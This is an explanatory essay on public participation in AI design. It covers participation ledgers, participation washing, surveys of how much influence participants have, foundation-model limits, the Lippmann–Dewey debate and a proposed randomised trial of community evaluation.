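A list without refusals is suspicious because any varied group will ask for some things that are impossible or contradict one another. Willingness to return is the weakest evidence of the six. People may come back for the fee or stay away because they are busy, so it helps to ask them why.

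*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a participation ledger, a shared record that would answer several of these questions. Suppose people at a planning workshop notice that AI-generated street designs leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. The ledger would hold their comment, the terms on which they gave it, the change engineers made in response, and a test made up of prompts and a scoring rubric. Engineers would rerun the test on every new version. If a later version failed, a community representative could ask the organisation using the system to pause that feature.

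Mushkani checked the public documents of four urban AI projects for this kind of evidence. Three projects only partly explained how participants' contributions led to particular changes, and the fourth didn't explain it at all. Only one gave its terms of payment. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell whether participants had any influence. No organisation had yet used the ledger in a working public service. Mushkani warns that organisations might concentrate on filling in the fields instead of sharing power.

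Asking again a year later can also show whether the difference lasted. For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers who had worked with outside partners on AI projects. Three said that the algorithms they had made for non-profit organisations were no longer in use after the handover. In some cases the researchers had moved to other universities, and in others the organisation had changed how it collected data. Some partners still gained funding or better data practices, so a project can be useful even if its algorithm is abandoned.

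### Two cases

The table below applies the six questions to Google's roundtable of outside experts and to collective alignment, OpenAI's use of public opinion to revise its Model Spec.

| Question | Google's roundtable | OpenAI's collective alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Open decision | Varied with each product team; members had no veto | How the Spec should handle requests on which people disagree; staff had the final say |
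| What participants said | Notes went to members and teams; the public has only a summary of themes | OpenAI released the data |
| What changed | A worksheet for employees, but no change linked to a named product | Clearer wording on political content |
| Refusals | Not published | Published, with reasons |
| Retest | Not published | Unclear; the test scenarios OpenAI later released cover the Spec as a whole |
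| Would they return? | Some members stayed for years and helped write the 2023 paper | 685 people took part in a later test |

OpenAI's record is much better, partly because a survey about a public document is easier to publish than confidential advice on unreleased products. An outsider can see that OpenAI's participants affected a written rule. Neither company has published enough to show that participants changed how a product behaves.

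### Participation washing

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned AI researchers about participation washing, which they had seen in other fields. In international development, for example, agencies had used local participation to overcome resistance to their schemes.

Sloane and colleagues describe three forms of participation. In participation as work, people improve a system through their labour, often without knowing it. For example, someone who picks out the traffic lights in a picture grid to get into a website may be labelling training data. In participation as consultation, an organisation asks people for their views at times it chooses. Participation as justice is a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. Participation washing often means describing work or consultation as if it were justice.

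Each form of participation requires something different from the organiser. People who contribute work should be able to consent or refuse, and they should be paid. Consultation has to suit the people and place concerned. Partnerships have to be lasting and open, which Sloane and colleagues think is almost impossible for a company that makes money from people's data.

They also point out that participation conflicts with growth. Software is profitable because a company can sell it in new places at little extra cost, but consulting people in each new place costs money. A company might therefore develop a health chatbot with patients in London, then sell it in Lagos as "developed with patients". The claim would be true, but the patients in Lagos would have had no influence. Anyone judging such a claim should compare where the participants lived with where people now use the product.

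The paper is a short position piece and doesn't measure how common participation washing is. Consultation is deceptive when a company overstates how much influence participants had, so the paper's criticism shouldn't be read as applying to all consultation. If a company has 20 blind users test its labels, rewrites the 12 they found confusing, and reports exactly that, it isn't deceiving anyone. Sloane and colleagues propose a searchable database of failed participation projects, which would be useful because companies have little reason to publish their own failures.

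### What participation can and cannot do

Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) share many of these concerns in *Power to the People?* but are more hopeful. Six of the seven authors worked at Google or its sister company DeepMind. They use three cases to show how much the results depend on who is in charge.

Masakhane is an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries who work on translation software for African languages. Members chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas. They produced 46 benchmarks, including ones for translating English into 39 African languages. But large companies have more data and computing power than Masakhane's members, so they may profit most from what the community shares.

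Māori speakers in New Zealand avoided this by keeping control of their data. In ten days in 2018, they recorded and labelled 300 hours of speech in their language. They then refused to give it to companies, arguing that any technology made from it should be built by Māori and benefit them first.

The third case, the Data Cards Playbook, is a set of group activities for documenting datasets. Its participants have fixed roles and tasks. They can make a dataset's description clearer, but they have little opportunity to ask what the data is for. A well-documented dataset could still help someone build a system for tracking refugees.

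Birhane and colleagues also warn against confusing inclusion with participation, since a person can belong to a group without ever influencing it. Every invitation leaves someone out, often the poorest people or those who can't read well. Participants also have to learn a lot before they can argue with engineers, and many don't have the time.

They add that the benefits of participation, such as confidence or new skills, are often slow to appear and hard to attribute to one project. A narrow comparison of costs and benefits may therefore make good work look wasteful. This is a fair defence of a community programme, but not of a company that claims to have fixed a specific fault, because the company can test whether the fix worked.

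### How often participants have real influence

In the best-known count, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors. For each project they asked why participation was needed, what was open to discussion, who was involved and what form participation took. They placed the answers on a scale that runs from consulting people to including them, collaborating with them and finally letting them own the project.

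| What participants did | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Helped shape the user interface | 80 |
| Expressed preferences or values, for example in interviews or surveys | 68 |
| Took part more than once | 18 |
| Helped shape the system's purpose and scope | 8 |
| Gave input on the model, such as which data it uses to make a prediction | 8 |
| Took part from beginning to end | 3 |
| Could decide against using AI | 0 |

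Participants influenced the purpose in eight of the 80 projects and the model in eight. These two groups may overlap, so between 10% and 20% of projects gave participants at least one of these kinds of influence. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects.

The zero in the last row is not as bad as it looks. A project that dropped AI after talking to residents would probably not have led to a paper on AI design, so the search would have missed it. In interviews, authors also said they had wanted to do more than they managed, and they blamed short deadlines, limited funding and managers' targets.

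*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) covers 131 projects from around the world. Mushkani included a project only if documents showed a way for outsiders to influence decisions, and left out those that had merely tested a product on users. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects (65%) and took part in evaluation in 57 (44%). These figures are higher than the earlier count's, but because of how the projects were selected, they don't show that practice has improved since 2023. Participation in building the model was still rare, with 16 projects involving people in training and nine in model development. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, so the collection probably misses many local projects elsewhere.

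Neither collection is a sample of commercial products. Kallina and colleagues' survey of practitioners comes closer, and it shows that companies' motives differ widely from the advice they receive. Of 29 organisations that publish guidance on responsible AI, 26 recommend involving outsiders in order to share decision-making power more widely. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason for involving people in their own project, while 58% wanted to understand people's needs.

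### Are general-purpose models out of reach?

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that communities can never have much influence over a model meant for everyone, a limit they call the participatory ceiling. They used Delgado and colleagues' scale to review attempts to involve the public in such models, and found that most reached only the lower levels.

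They give two reasons for it. First, a few companies control the models and have little incentive to share decisions with outsiders. Second, people know most about their own circumstances, while a general-purpose model isn't designed for any particular setting. For example, a teacher can say a lot about what an AI tutor should do in class, but may struggle to say whether it is more important for a model to be respectful or to make its intentions clear.

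In one experiment, Anthropic asked about 1,000 American adults to vote on principles for a model or propose their own. It then trained a model on the principles that had wide support and left out the more controversial ones, such as those on whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first. The public therefore had the least influence on the questions that divided it most. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) places one-off paid surveys at the lowest level of participation, however many people answer.

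Suresh and colleagues propose adding participation at two levels above the general model, which they call the foundation. The "subfloor" serves a whole field, such as healthcare, and the "surface" is a particular application. For example, hospitals might want software that turns doctor-patient conversations into medical notes. At the subfloor, patient organisations could pool recordings of dialects that speech software handles badly and use them to adapt a shared model. They could also decide which risks to check, such as errors in the care of Black mothers. At the surface, each hospital and its patients would then decide whether to use the software at all, without having to repeat the checks that the patient organisations had already done.

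These examples are hypothetical, although the researchers discussed each with an expert in the field. Someone would have to pay for the middle level, and an adapted model can inherit faults that the organisations can't repair. The civil-society partners of Samiksha, the Indian benchmark, already do part of this work by helping to define good answers in health, law and other subjects, but they don't control any of the models it tests.

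People who work directly with developers can answer that limited influence is still worth having. One industry practitioner told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often means two hours of someone's time, but that this is "better than nothing". That is a weak defence, since a company can also use those two hours to claim credit it hasn't earned. A stronger defence is that fixing a fault in the general model can improve every product built on it, while a hospital using the model can only work around the fault. After OpenAI worked with clinicians on conversations with people in distress, it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its future models.

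This case shows that outsiders can affect a general-purpose model if the question is narrow enough. The clinicians advised on a kind of conversation they knew well, rather than on the model's values in general. The objection about control still applies, because OpenAI chose the clinicians and made the decisions. Suresh and colleagues argue that consulting people isn't enough by itself, but they don't want developers to stop doing it. A sensible division would be for developers to ask outsiders specific questions about the model, and for people in each field to decide where to use it.

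### Should the public or experts decide?

Two American writers of the 1920s disagreed about a similar question. In *Public Opinion* and *The Phantom Public*, the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life had become too complicated for citizens to have an informed opinion on everything, and that propaganda could easily mislead those who tried. He wanted specialists to deal with the substance of most problems, while the public supported or opposed those specialists according to whether they followed fair rules. Applied to AI, this would leave evaluation to trained evaluators. The public would insist that the evaluators be independent and publish their results, but wouldn't choose the tests.

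The philosopher John Dewey thought that experts should do the investigating, but that they could not work out alone what people need. He believed that experts who lose touch with everyone else begin to serve their own interests. He also thought that people affected by the same problem could become a public by discussing it, and could learn to judge what the experts' findings mean for them. On this view, a public red-teaming event should both help the company find new faults and leave participants better able to question the company. Their discussion may also raise matters that no test covers, such as who loses work because of the system.

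Lippmann's objection is serious for anyone who asks people to judge a complicated system after a ten-minute introduction, but it is partly an argument for giving them more time and better information. It also applies only to questions that expertise can settle, such as whether a dose is dangerous, where a vote would be useless. The psychiatrists who disagreed about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI all had the relevant training. They disagreed about what users are owed, and patients have as much right to an opinion on that as psychiatrists do.

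Even Dewey's argument doesn't give authority to a panel that a company has picked. Birhane and colleagues say that participation organised by private bodies can't replace democratic institutions, especially on matters such as law enforcement, where the state can use force. A thousand people who approve of a face recognition system in a company's survey have no mandate to accept it on behalf of a city, whereas residents can at least vote out an elected council that accepts it.

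### Does community input improve products?

Delgado and colleagues distinguish two reasons for participation. It may lead to better results, or it may simply be right to give people a say in what affects them. Experiments can test only whether participation leads to better results.

Much of the evidence so far is indirect. The STAR red-teaming study showed that the choice of judges affects the score, but the researchers didn't repair a chatbot with each set of judgements and compare the results. OpenAI's results after working with clinicians don't separate the clinicians' contribution from the engineers'. The review by Deng and colleagues found that controlled experiments are rare across research on responsible AI work.

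Comparing one product before and after consultation can easily mislead. Teams tend to ask for help when a product is doing badly, and unusually bad results often improve without any help. The company may also have switched to a better model in the meantime.

A convincing study would assign community input at random. Suppose several companies put forward 120 chatbot features, such as benefits advice for people with irregular incomes, each with a known group of users. Researchers randomly pick 60 for community-based evaluation. The teams behind the other 60 get the same money and time for their own testing, because otherwise any improvement might come only from the extra attention.

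Six months later, assessors who don't know which features had community input read a random sample of ordinary conversations with members of each group and look for serious faults. The companies fix the criteria in advance, but the original participants shouldn't write them, because the teams they advised would then already know what was being tested. Other members of the same communities could write some of the criteria, and specialists could write the rest.

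Suppose serious faults occur in 10% of conversations after internal testing and 6% after community input. If all conversations were independent, each half of the study would need about 720 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.06 × 0.94) / (0.10 − 0.06)² ≈ 717

But conversations about the same feature resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent one would. If the correlation between them is 0.05, each half needs about 29 conversations from each of its 60 features, or 1,740 in total. With only 20 features in each half, the study could never reach the required precision, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of conversations about one feature is worth only 20 independent ones (1 / 0.05). Each half would therefore have the equivalent of at most 400 independent conversations.

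Few companies could supply 120 features, so several would have to cooperate. They might be more willing if every team eventually received community input and the draw decided only the order. The teams still waiting would serve as the comparison.

A single company can start with a much cheaper test. It gives the same version of a product to its own testers and to a community panel, with equal hours and pay. Assessors then rate the seriousness of each fault on a combined list, without knowing who found it, and the company counts the serious faults that only the panel found. This count can't show that the product will improve, but if the panel finds nothing serious that the staff missed, a larger trial is unlikely to find much benefit from fixing the faults the panel found.
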